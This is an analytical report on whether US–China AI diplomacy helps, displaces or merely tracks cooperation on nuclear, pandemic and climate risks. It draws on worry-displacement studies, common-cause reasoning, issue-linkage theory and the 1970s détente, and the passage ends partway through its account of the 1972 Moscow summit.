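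*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) distinguished worry from attention and found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as Covid spread but worry about it did not. Weber, one of the researchers, had popularised the idea of a finite pool of worry. An earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When people became more worried about Covid, they tended to become more worried about climate change too.

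Other results are less tidy:

- *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small decrease in worry about climate.
- *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets and found that those about climate expressed less fear when Covid surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.
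- Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians during the war. Of those who said it had changed their lives completely, 56% were very or fairly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Anxious people may have given high answers to both questions.

For diplomacy, the results on attention matter more than those on worry, because a diplomat may be as worried about pandemics as ever and still have no time for the negotiations. Even so, how much attention fell in 2020 is a poor guide to the effect of AI talks. Covid shut offices, filled the news for months and touched almost everyone, which AI talks don't do. It also delayed that year's NPT Review Conference and UN climate conference, but mainly because delegates couldn't safely travel and meet, so the delays aren't evidence that diplomats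 had stopped paying attention.

Weber also described a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a danger often take one step against it and then stop, even if several would be better. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. A government might sign an AI agreement, feel that it has dealt with catastrophic risk, and lose interest in other catastrophic risks. This is only a conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested the bias on governments, and Weber's examples concern several responses to one danger, not responses to separate dangers.

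### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract people?

The most direct test involving AI is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, headlines about benefits, or no headlines. The first experiment then asked what AI could do, the second asked how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third asked all three questions.

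The alarming headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 on a five-point scale. In the second, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter were 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result suggesting that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

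This is good evidence about how headlines affect public opinion in the short run. But participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, whereas a ministry can't send one expert to two meetings at once. The ratings also compare AI's distant risks with its immediate ones, and the article reports no results on nuclear war, pandemics or climate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

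### Who believes that AI crowds out other concerns

Most of the well-known complaints are about competition within AI policy. In a 2023 editorial quoted by *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They wanted governments to act on the harms AI was already causing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. Hoes and Gilardi cite them as also arguing that talk of extinction serves technology companies' interests.

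The House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also criticizes wealthy countries, on behalf of poorer ones, for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

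*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics blame such talk for hype and investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain the investment, and the investment could explain the growing concern. Even if the talk increased hype, that would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

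People can accept the complaint about present harms and still welcome AI talks that deal with bias or disinformation. Few prominent people make the separate claim that AI displaces work on nuclear weapons, climate or health. The closest example is a remark in the *Washington Post* in 2023, also reported in *Big bang, low bar*. Critics quoted there said that people focused on AI's existential risk obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". But they were describing a movement at elite universities, and students could be obsessed with AI without changing a foreign ministry's priorities.

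The claim could be true even though it lacks advocates. If pandemic talks lost staff to AI talks, a pandemic negotiator might notice only that a colleague had moved, and would have little reason to complain about AI in public.

### Whether a new issue can enlarge the total

Defenders of AI diplomacy can reply that the amount of attention people give to catastrophic risks isn't fixed. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument about different worries within AI, citing Hoes and Gilardi. Many people who warn about AI also present it as adding to older risks. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling for AI risk to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

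Crowding out can be measured in donations. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* studied Americans who gave to the Red Cross after foreign disasters. Each extra dollar for the charity came with 42 cents less in political donations. When campaign advertising increased political giving instead, each extra dollar came with 33 cents less for the Red Cross. Total giving still grew in both cases.

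Time could be displaced in the same way. If an extra hour of AI diplomacy displaced work on other risks at the 42-cent rate, the total time spent on catastrophic risks would grow by about 35 minutes, but the other risks would lose about 25. A larger total therefore doesn't rebut the crowding-out view by itself. The other risks avoid a loss only if AI brings them at least as much new attention as it takes. Displacement could also be worse in leaders' meetings than in these donations, because a president's schedule is harder to expand than a pool of money.

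Some risks are more likely than others to gain attention from AI talks. In their 2020 presentation, Sisco and colleagues reported that attention to climate and terrorism fell as attention to Covid rose, but attention to unemployment increased, presumably because people were losing their jobs in the pandemic. Leaders who discuss how an AI model could help terrorists make a virus are also discussing biological weapons. Climate change has no such obvious link to AI safety, so it is more likely to lose time on their agenda.

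## The case that relations between states drive both

Sceptics doubt that AI diplomacy either carries over into cooperation on other risks or crowds it out. They think two governments discuss AI, nuclear weapons and climate change when their interests and relations allow it, and stop when they don't. On this view, cooperation on other risks would probably be the same if governments had never begun to talk about AI.

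The Chinese government has stated this view plainly. In September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the American climate envoy John Kerry, who was in Tianjin for negotiations, that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship. Wang said that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Climate talks stopped the next year, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In 2023, Wang again told Kerry that climate cooperation depended on the wider relationship, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023).

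Unlike the spread of a desert, the 2022 suspension of the talks was a choice, made by Wang's own government. It was therefore a hostage effect as well as a sign of bad relations. Either way, the talks stopped because of a quarrel over Taiwan, not because of the state of diplomacy on other global risks.

### Realists and institutionalists

Political scientists had a version of this argument after the Cold War, when Western governments hoped that bodies such as NATO and the European Community would keep the peace. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, replied that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". By an institution he meant a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, usually with an organisation attached. His theory, realism, assumes that no authority stands above states. Each state can hurt others and none can be sure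 what the others intend, so each looks after its own survival and tries to become more powerful than its rivals. On this view, the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves, so the rules largely reflect the balance of power.

Mearsheimer accepted that rivals cooperate, as they did in the arms control agreements of the Cold War, but he thought two worries limit how much. Governments fear that the other side will cheat, especially on weapons, where cheating might bring a decisive advantage. They also care about relative gains, so a government may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would benefit more. Cooperation doesn't end the rivalry either, since Europe's great powers cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 and still went to war.

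Concern about relative gains could explain why talks on AI and nuclear weapons stall together. CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* cites estimates of about 620 Chinese nuclear warheads, against 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian ones. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told CNA that China can't cut its arsenal unless the United States and Russia first make substantial cuts. On AI, McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is eight months behind the United States and believes it can catch up. An agreement that froze both countries where they stand would preserve an American lead in either field. Beijing therefore has a similar reason to refuse an agreement in each, and one refusal need not have caused the other.

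Keohane and Martin (1995) pointed out in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that NATO and the European Community were both expanding, although Mearsheimer had suggested in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the Community would probably weaken. They also asked why governments would spend money and risk their reputations on institutions that make no difference.

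They agreed that states create institutions to serve their interests, but claimed that, for any given balance of power and interests, it still matters whether an institution exists. One reason is that a government that knows little about its rival's intentions may plan for the worst, and reliable information can make less drastic policies possible. They cited as evidence Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution, which found that treaty rules on the kinds of tanks ships may use had greatly affected deliberate oil discharges at sea.

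But in Mitchell's case, rules about oil changed what ships did with oil, while carry-over requires AI talks to change what governments do about other risks. Keohane and Martin could be right about institutions in general even if the AI talks do nothing for nuclear or biological risk. The US–China dialogue is also a weak institution by Mearsheimer's definition, because it has few rules so far.

Realism also has trouble explaining recent events. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 and promised a nuclear dialogue in 2026, although the balance of power had changed little in between. The distribution of power may explain why Beijing refuses deep cuts, but the timing of its talks must depend on something that can change within months.

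### What the US–China relationship allows

The US-China trade truce of October 2025 is an obvious candidate for a common cause of AI diplomacy and cooperation on other catastrophic risks. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from an American foreign-policy institute, the analyst Amanda Hsiao calls it a "tactical truce". During 2025, the two governments had raised tariffs high enough to stop trade and used export controls that could have paralysed supply chains. Hsiao expected relative stability for the rest of 2026 because each side now recognised how much economic pain the other could inflict. She still thought strategic competition drove the relationship.

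Better relations brought agreements on much besides AI. Liu (2026) lists aircraft, beef, poultry and critical minerals among the commercial results that the White House announced after the May summit, where Trump and Xi also agreed to resume AI talks. Talks about AI are not a plausible cause of those trade results, so if nuclear diplomacy improved at the same time as trade, the truce might explain both. Fudan University credits the May meeting with promoting a new vision of the whole relationship and helping to bring AI into the countries' strategic dialogue, so in its account, too, better relations led to AI talks.

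McGuire told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Before the May summit, he had argued that dialogue would not change Beijing's view of AI safety, and that Washington first had to change the "structural conditions", in his opinion by tightening chip controls and widening its lead. He compared this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on the hotline and a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Someone who didn't know about the crisis might easily conclude, wrongly, that the hotline led to the treaty.

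Despite his scepticism, McGuire accepts that an AI dialogue could build relationships and help prepare for later negotiations. He also thinks that China's long distrust of arms control shapes its attitude to AI safety, which would mean that one issue influences another.

How much relations limit cooperation may also depend on what the talks attempt. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats the dialogue like an arms control negotiation, in which each side accepts limits on its models. Governments too suspicious of each other to accept such limits might still agree to warn each other of accidents. Daniel Salisbury of the International Institute for Strategic Studies made a similar distinction about nuclear weapons, telling CNA that the security climate makes cuts unlikely but that talks on reducing risks are more realistic.

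### How a common cause misleads

Suppose relations between two countries are good half the time. The countries hold AI talks with probability 0.8 when relations are good and 0.2 when they are bad, and nuclear talks with probability 0.6 when relations are good and 0.1 when they are bad. In either case, holding one kind of talks doesn't change the probability of holding the other. Over 100 months, we would expect the following.

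| Relations | AI talks | Months | Months with nuclear talks | Share with nuclear talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Good | No | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Bad | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Bad | No | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All months | Yes | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All months | No | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Nuclear talks take place in 50% of the months with AI talks and only 20% of the months without them, but AI talks have no effect on the chance of nuclear talks. AI talks are a sign that relations are probably good, and good relations make nuclear talks more likely. An observer who didn't know about relations would probably conclude that AI talks more than double the chance of nuclear talks.

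The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that a common cause "screens off" two events from each other, meaning that they are no longer correlated once one accounts for the cause. In good months, the probability of both kinds of talks is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, as expected if the two were unrelated. Over all months it is 0.25, well above the 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 expected if they were unrelated.

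A common cause can also hide crowding out. Suppose AI talks cut the chance of nuclear talks by a quarter, from 60% to 45% when relations are good and from 10% to 7.5% when they are bad. If AI talks mostly take place when relations are good, nuclear talks could still occur 37.5% of the time when there are AI talks and only 20% of the time when there are none. AI talks would then appear to help nuclear talks while actually making them less likely, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

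Analysts could solve the problem by comparing good months only with good months, and bad with bad, if they could tell them apart. But if they misjudged relations at random in a fifth of all months, the original example would still mislead them. Among the months they judged good, nuclear talks would take place in 57% of those with AI talks and 35% of those without. Judging relations by whether the two governments are talking is worse, because it makes the sceptical view true by definition. Tariffs, arms sales and military incidents are better measures.

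Even a perfect measure of relations would not rule out that AI talks improved relations, which then led to nuclear talks. In that case, relations would still screen off one set of talks from the other, but the AI talks would have contributed to the nuclear talks. The encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that something can meet the formal conditions without being a common cause. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether relations improved before or after the AI talks. The truce came seven months before Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks, so the talks did not cause it, though they may have helped it last.

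### Tests that separate the three views

Since a correlation fits all three views, the evidence has to come from details on which they disagree.

| Test | Carry-over | Crowding out | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which talks came first? | AI talks, then progress on the other risk | AI talks, then less work on the other risk | Better relations, then both kinds of talks in either order |
| Did governments reuse officials and channels? | Yes, and this helped the other talks | Officials moved to AI and nobody took over their old work | Perhaps, but separate teams would have achieved as much |
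| Did cooperation survive a downturn? | More of it survived where AI talks had built trust or channels | Work on other risks recovered if AI talks stopped | No, talks stopped together and resumed together |
| Did other issues lose time, staff or money when AI gained? | No, or they gained more than they lost | Yes, especially issues that leaders rank low | No, they gained and lost together as relations changed |
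| Did costly steps have more effect than declarations? | Yes, if carry-over works through trust | Only if they took more time | No, neither affected other risks |

The order of talks is easy to establish but is weak evidence. Suppose relations have just improved and, in the first month, AI talks start with probability 0.8 and nuclear talks independently start with probability 0.6. AI talks then start alone 32% of the time and nuclear talks start alone 12% of the time. When only one kind starts that month, it is AI in 73% of cases, because AI talks are easier to begin. Nuclear progress before any AI talks would be more informative, since AI talks could not have caused it.

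The reuse of officials and channels is harder to attribute to relations between states, but it matters which kind of diplomacy borrowed from the other. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, suggested before the May summit that the two leaders could order officials in newly revived military talks to develop principles for military AI. AI diplomacy would then be borrowing a channel from military diplomacy. If officials moved to AI diplomacy, it also matters whether anyone took over their old work.

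Keohane and Martin suggested looking for cases where underlying conditions changed quickly while institutions stayed much the same. A sudden crisis between Washington and Beijing would be such a case if the AI incident channel stayed open. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of tension. If health or nuclear officials used it during a dispute that had closed their usual channels, good relations could not explain their continued contact.

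Such cases are rare. The numerical example has only ten bad months with AI talks, and only one of those also has nuclear talks. If AI talks doubled the chance of nuclear talks in bad times, the expected number would be two instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. Keohane and Martin argued that the effect of institutions varies with power and interests, so AI talks might help nuclear diplomacy when relations are good and do nothing when they are bad. A collapse therefore wouldn't refute carry-over. It also wouldn't prove much if only unofficial talks survived. The dialogue that Hass and Edelman discuss has continued despite strategic competition, but its participants don't need to commit their governments to anything.

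Losses of time, staff and money are the most distinctive sign of crowding out. The sceptical view accounts for them least well outside the great powers, because relations between Washington and Beijing would hardly explain why a small foreign ministry had moved staff from health to AI. A fall in pandemic funding as AI funding rises is not enough to show crowding out, since a government may be cutting its foreign commitments generally. The evidence for crowding out would be stronger if issues that share officials or budgets with AI lost more than issues that don't.

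Most of the agreements leaders have reached so far are declarations. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen statement, The Korea Times reported, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called for action beyond rhetoric. If governments later take steps on AI that require them to give something up, and nuclear cooperation follows, a sceptic can reply that governments take such steps mostly when relations are already good. A fair comparison would therefore be between these steps and declarations made when relations were about equally good or bad. A prompt Chinese report of an AI accident during a dispute over Taiwan would be more revealing than the same report during a truce.

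## When linking issues helps agreement and when it backfires

Two governments can deliberately tie cooperation on AI to cooperation on another risk. They might cover AI and nuclear weapons in one deal, or one might threaten to end AI cooperation if the other hides an outbreak. Political scientists call this issue linkage. It can make agreement possible when the governments couldn't reach one on either issue alone, but it can also destroy an agreement that would otherwise have lasted.

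### Trading one concession for another

Suppose the United States wants China to give notice of its missile tests, and China wants to buy more advanced AI chips. The invented numbers below show what each step is worth to each government.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| China gives notice of missile tests | +5 | −2 |
| United States sells more chips | −2 | +4 |
| Both | +3 | +2 |

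China would refuse to share missile data on its own, and the United States would refuse to give China access to chips on its own, but both gain from the package. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain how such packages let countries complete more mutually beneficial agreements. The United States could offer cash instead of chips, but a president would find it hard to defend paying a rival for missile data.

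Tollison and Willett also observed that in most of the well-publicised attempts at linkage, a country used its advantage on one issue to try to get its way on another, as Henry Kissinger did with the Soviet Union. In the example, Washington could threaten to end chip sales it already allows. China would lose 2 by giving notice of its tests and 4 by refusing, so it would probably comply. But it would end up worse off than before and have a strong reason to find other chips.

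Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can also ruin a deal. If China also asked for fewer American arms sales to Taiwan, with a loss of 4 for the United States and a gain of 1 for China, the package would leave the United States at −1. The negotiators could drop the request, but Chinese leaders who had raised it publicly might find it awkward to sign without it.

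The bargain also depends on how much Americans think they lose by giving up the chips. McGuire, who favours tighter chip controls, would presumably put the loss far above 2. If it is above 5, notice of missile tests is not enough to make up for it. Even making the offer is risky, because a rival may take it as a sign of weakness, as the political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992.

### Using one agreement to enforce another

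No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise, so an agreement between them lasts only while each government expects to gain more from keeping it than from cheating. Linking the agreement to other issues can change what each government expects to gain.

The theory of issue linkage comes from research on price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied companies that compete in several markets. As Neubauer (1999) explains, these companies can punish one that cheats in every market they share, so the fear of losing profits in one market can keep prices high in another. Economists later applied the idea to governments.

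Suppose cooperation is worth *c* a year to a government. Cheating brings a one-time gain of *g*, after which the other side stops cooperating for good. The discount factor, *d*, is how much a benefit of 1 next year is worth today. A government that cheats loses *c* in every later year, a loss worth *c*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), or *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*), today. It keeps the agreement if *g* is no larger than this. If *d* is 0.8, it keeps the agreement as long as the gain from cheating is no more than four times the yearly benefit.

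| Agreement | Yearly benefit | Value of future cooperation | Gain from cheating | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 12 | 8 | Yes, with 4 to spare |
| Sharing pandemic data | 2 | 8 | 10 | No, it falls short by 2 |
| Both, linked | 5 | 20 | 18 | Yes, with 2 to spare |

Under the link, a government that hides pandemic data also loses the AI agreement, so if it cheats at all, it may as well cheat on both. It would then gain 18 and lose 20, so it does better to comply. The threat of losing the AI agreement was more than enough to deter cheating on AI, and the link uses the excess to deter cheating on pandemics.

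Ecuador won permission to retaliate against European restrictions on bananas by ignoring its intellectual-property obligations towards the European Union (Limão 2002, *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*). The World Trade Organization had authorised this link between issues in advance and ruled on when Ecuador could use it, but nobody could give a similar ruling on a link between AI and pandemics.

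Now suppose that cheating on AI is worth 11 instead of 8. The AI agreement still survives alone, because its future is worth 12. But linking the issues destroys it, because cheating on both gains 21 and forfeits a future worth only 20.

Governments lose both agreements only if they have committed to keeping all of the package or none of it. Limão points out that in Bernheim and Whinston's theory, companies that can punish across markets always achieve at least as much collusion as they would without that ability. If they haven't made an all-or-nothing commitment, governments could likewise give up on pandemic data and keep the AI agreement.

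Limão's own model, in which two countries cooperate on tariffs and environmental taxes, shows that linkage may help one issue at the expense of another. In the table, the AI agreement has more enforcement power than it needs. But governments might already have deepened that agreement until it needed all of that power, for example to a yearly benefit of 3.5 and a gain from cheating of 14. To support the pandemic agreement as well, they would have to make the AI agreement less ambitious again. Returning to the original version would raise the total yearly benefit from 3.5 to 5, but cooperation on AI would decline. Limão finds this trade-off unavoidable when the issues are unrelated and governments have already taken each as far as they can enforce it.

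The trade-off can disappear when the issues are related. Giancarlo Spagnolo argues in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* that linkage creates extra enforcement power when issues are substitutes and has the opposite effect when they are complements. Issues are substitutes when a government gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. Military AI and nuclear weapons may be substitutes, because a government that had secretly gained a decisive lead in one might get little more from cheating on the other.

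An AI accident and an outbreak it caused look more like complements. Investigators of the outbreak would probably discover the accident, so hiding only the accident would achieve little. A government would be much more tempted to hide both, and a link between the two issues would have to deter that.

### How a link spreads failure

Agreements also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as an election or a military incident. Suppose three agreements each have an independent 90% chance of surviving the year. The governments will probably lose one at some point, but the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a thousand. If they link the agreements so that one rupture ends all three, that chance rises to about 27%, because the probability that none ruptures is 0.9³, or about 73%.

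The average number of agreements that survive the year falls from 2.7 to 2.2. A link could still be worthwhile if it made governments more careful, but it would have to cut each agreement's yearly risk of ending from 10% to about 3.5% to bring the average back to 2.7. The link would do no extra damage in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, that would have ended all three agreements anyway.

A higher risk of rupture also weakens enforcement, because governments care less about benefits they may never receive. In the original example of AI and pandemic data, suppose *d* = 0.8 already includes each agreement's own risk of ending by accident. If the link exposes each agreement to a further 10% risk of ending because the other does, *d* falls to 0.72 and future cooperation is worth only about 2.6 times the yearly benefit. The linked agreement is then worth 12.9, less than the 18 a government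 could gain by cheating.

But a link can keep governments in an agreement that disappoints them. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue Linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, model two governments that sign two agreements before they know how well each will turn out. Each government later learns its own results, which the other can't verify, and decides whether to leave. If the agreements are separate, a government leaves any that turned out badly, but if they are linked, it must leave both or neither.

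In this example, each of two agreements has an independent 80% chance of turning out well for each government, and is worth 10 to that government if it does. The table shows the average value of the two agreements to each government, depending on how much it loses by staying in one that turned out badly.

| Loss from a bad result | Separate agreements | Linked agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
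| 9 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

If a bad result means a loss of 4, a government with one good result and one bad result stays in both agreements, and its partner benefits. If the loss is 9, the government still stays, but its losses slightly outweigh the gains from linking. If the loss is 12, one bad result makes a government leave both. Long and colleagues conclude that separate agreements are better when the uncertainty is large enough.

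They also find that linkage works best when both issues are about equally likely to succeed. By this standard, an AI incident channel and a limit on warheads would be a poor match, because both governments have already agreed to the channel but China has long resisted limits on its arsenal.

### Evidence from alliances and experiments

The best historical evidence on linkage comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) examines whether European governments were more likely to form an alliance if one of them also offered a trade concession. Collections of treaties include only successful negotiations, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed ones. He found 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 failed. He compared negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar negotiations that did not.

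Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer increased the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a result that Poast also reports in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. But historians may have overlooked some offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this, Poast estimated an effect of at most 23 points.

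Before 1860, trade offers seem to have reduced the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. One likely reason is that other governments did not yet value free trade and suspected Britain's motives for promoting it. In 1816, for example, Britain would help Spain put down rebellions in its colonies only if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain refused. If this explanation is right, linkage helps only when the other side wants what it is offered.

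These estimates rest on very few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, and Poast advised great caution about the earlier period. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when they were already close to agreement, which would exaggerate the benefit. His comparisons can correct for differences that historians recorded, such as the number of states involved, but not for how much the negotiators privately wanted a deal.

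The dissertation also tests whether linkage helps governments keep their promises, by looking at buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are therefore risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often. Poast concludes that linkage should be useful in nearly any context, but that seems too strong for the United States and China. Allies usually want each other to grow richer, whereas Washington restricts chip sales because it fears what China would do with the chips.

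Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Multigame Contact* (2024), Laferrière, Montez and colleagues had people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Playing both games with one partner did not increase cooperation overall. Many players linked the games, which helped some pairs cooperate in both but made pairs less likely to cooperate in only one. An earlier experiment by Phillips and Mason, which Limão cites, found that facing the same rival in two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

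Linkage can also weaken opposition at home. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) covers American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, where farmers' lobbies often block concessions. Davis argues that adding other issues gives other groups more reason to support a deal, and that international institutions make the link more credible. Chip companies might similarly support a nuclear agreement that let them sell more to China. But the US–China dialogue has no institution that would make such a link credible.

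### What AI concessions could buy

A government that wants to trade AI concessions for steps on nuclear weapons, health or climate would need to offer something valuable that it could stop providing if the other side broke the deal.

| Concession | Value to the receiver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High, since Beijing has objected to the restrictions | Future sales only | Nuclear transparency |
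| Access to advanced models | Depends on how good the receiver's own models are | Yes, if the model runs on the giver's computers | Faster sharing of outbreak data |
| Methods for testing models | Modest, and both sides benefit | No, once the receiver has learned them | None needed |

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to trade, and it has already traded them, though not for safety. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were part of negotiations over rare-earth magnets. This was a change from two years earlier, when his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, turned down Chinese requests to ease export controls, saying that Washington did not negotiate on matters of national security. Washington tightened the controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, which doesn't suggest that it was trading chips for the promised nuclear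 dialogue.

Proposals to exchange AI concessions for progress on another catastrophic risk are hard to find. Most proposed bargains cover only AI. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with other countries, and prevent outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

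A wider bargain might make more sense for pandemics and climate, where many countries benefit from cooperation whether or not they contribute. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) discusses linkage as a way to build larger coalitions on such problems. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a related "climate club" whose members would charge tariffs on imports from non-members. Nordhaus calculated that even small tariffs could hold together a large coalition to cut emissions, according to *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's thesis that reviews this research.

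AI-producing countries could do something similar by giving access to medical AI models only to governments that share outbreak data promptly. But Long and colleagues warn that a link may attract countries to one agreement while driving them away from the other. Some governments might buy less restricted models elsewhere and stay out of both. The threat to withhold a medical model would also be hard to carry out during an epidemic, when refusing help could lead to deaths in the donor country too.

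### Why governments keep issues apart

Vaaßen notes that separate agreements are far more common than linked ones, although most theory favours linkage. One explanation is that linked negotiations take more work. If two separate negotiations each have four possible outcomes, officials must assess eight outcomes, but if the two are combined, they must assess 16. Specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons would also have to explain their subjects to each other before they could judge what to trade.

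Governments may also try to separate issues to protect useful talks from their other disputes, but one government can't do this if the other insists on linking them. The Biden administration offered Russia nuclear arms control talks despite the war in Ukraine. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected the offer, saying that Moscow could not separate arms control from American support for Kyiv. Wang Yi had made a similar objection about climate in 2021.

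An AI incident channel is especially ill-suited to linkage. It exists mainly to prevent misunderstandings when relations are bad, which is also when either government would be most likely to carry out a threat to close it. If Washington and Beijing made the channel conditional on progress in nuclear talks, they could lose it in the middle of a crisis.

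## US–Soviet détente as a precedent

During the 1970s, American and Soviet leaders had to decide how closely to tie arms control to the rest of their relationship. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow, and within a week their governments signed agreements on the environment, health, space, science, naval incidents and nuclear weapons. The summit was the high point of détente, a relaxation of Cold War tension that began in the late 1960s and ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Because détente is over, historians can see which kinds of cooperation came first, which helped others, and which survived when relations collapsed.

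### The Moscow summit, day by day

Nixon arrived on 22 May. The two governments announced one or two agreements a day and finished with a joint statement, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Communique Following Discussions With Soviet Leaders* (1972). "ABM" stands for anti-ballistic missile and "SALT" for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

| Date | Agreement | Main terms | Who led the work |
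|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Environmental protection | Joint research; a committee meeting yearly | Russell Train, Nixon's environmental adviser |
| 23 May | Medical science and public health | Research on cancer, heart disease and environmental health | The health ministers, Elliot Richardson and Boris Petrovsky |
| 24 May | Space | A joint flight by American and Soviet crews in 1975 | NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences |
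| 24 May | Science and technology | A joint commission to choose projects | Edward David, Nixon's science adviser |
| 25 May | Incidents at sea | Rules against dangerous harassment | The two navies |
| 26 May | ABM Treaty | At most two missile-defence sites each | Arms control delegations; Henry Kissinger in private |
| 26 May | SALT I interim agreement | A five-year ceiling on long-range missiles | The same negotiators |
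| 29 May | Basic Principles | A promise of mutual restraint | Soviet officials wrote the draft |

Officials had settled much of this before Nixon arrived. In February, the two health ministers set up a joint committee by exchanging letters. In early April, George Low and Glynn Lunney of NASA flew to Moscow and agreed on how to manage the joint space flight, which allowed the leaders to put it on their agenda.

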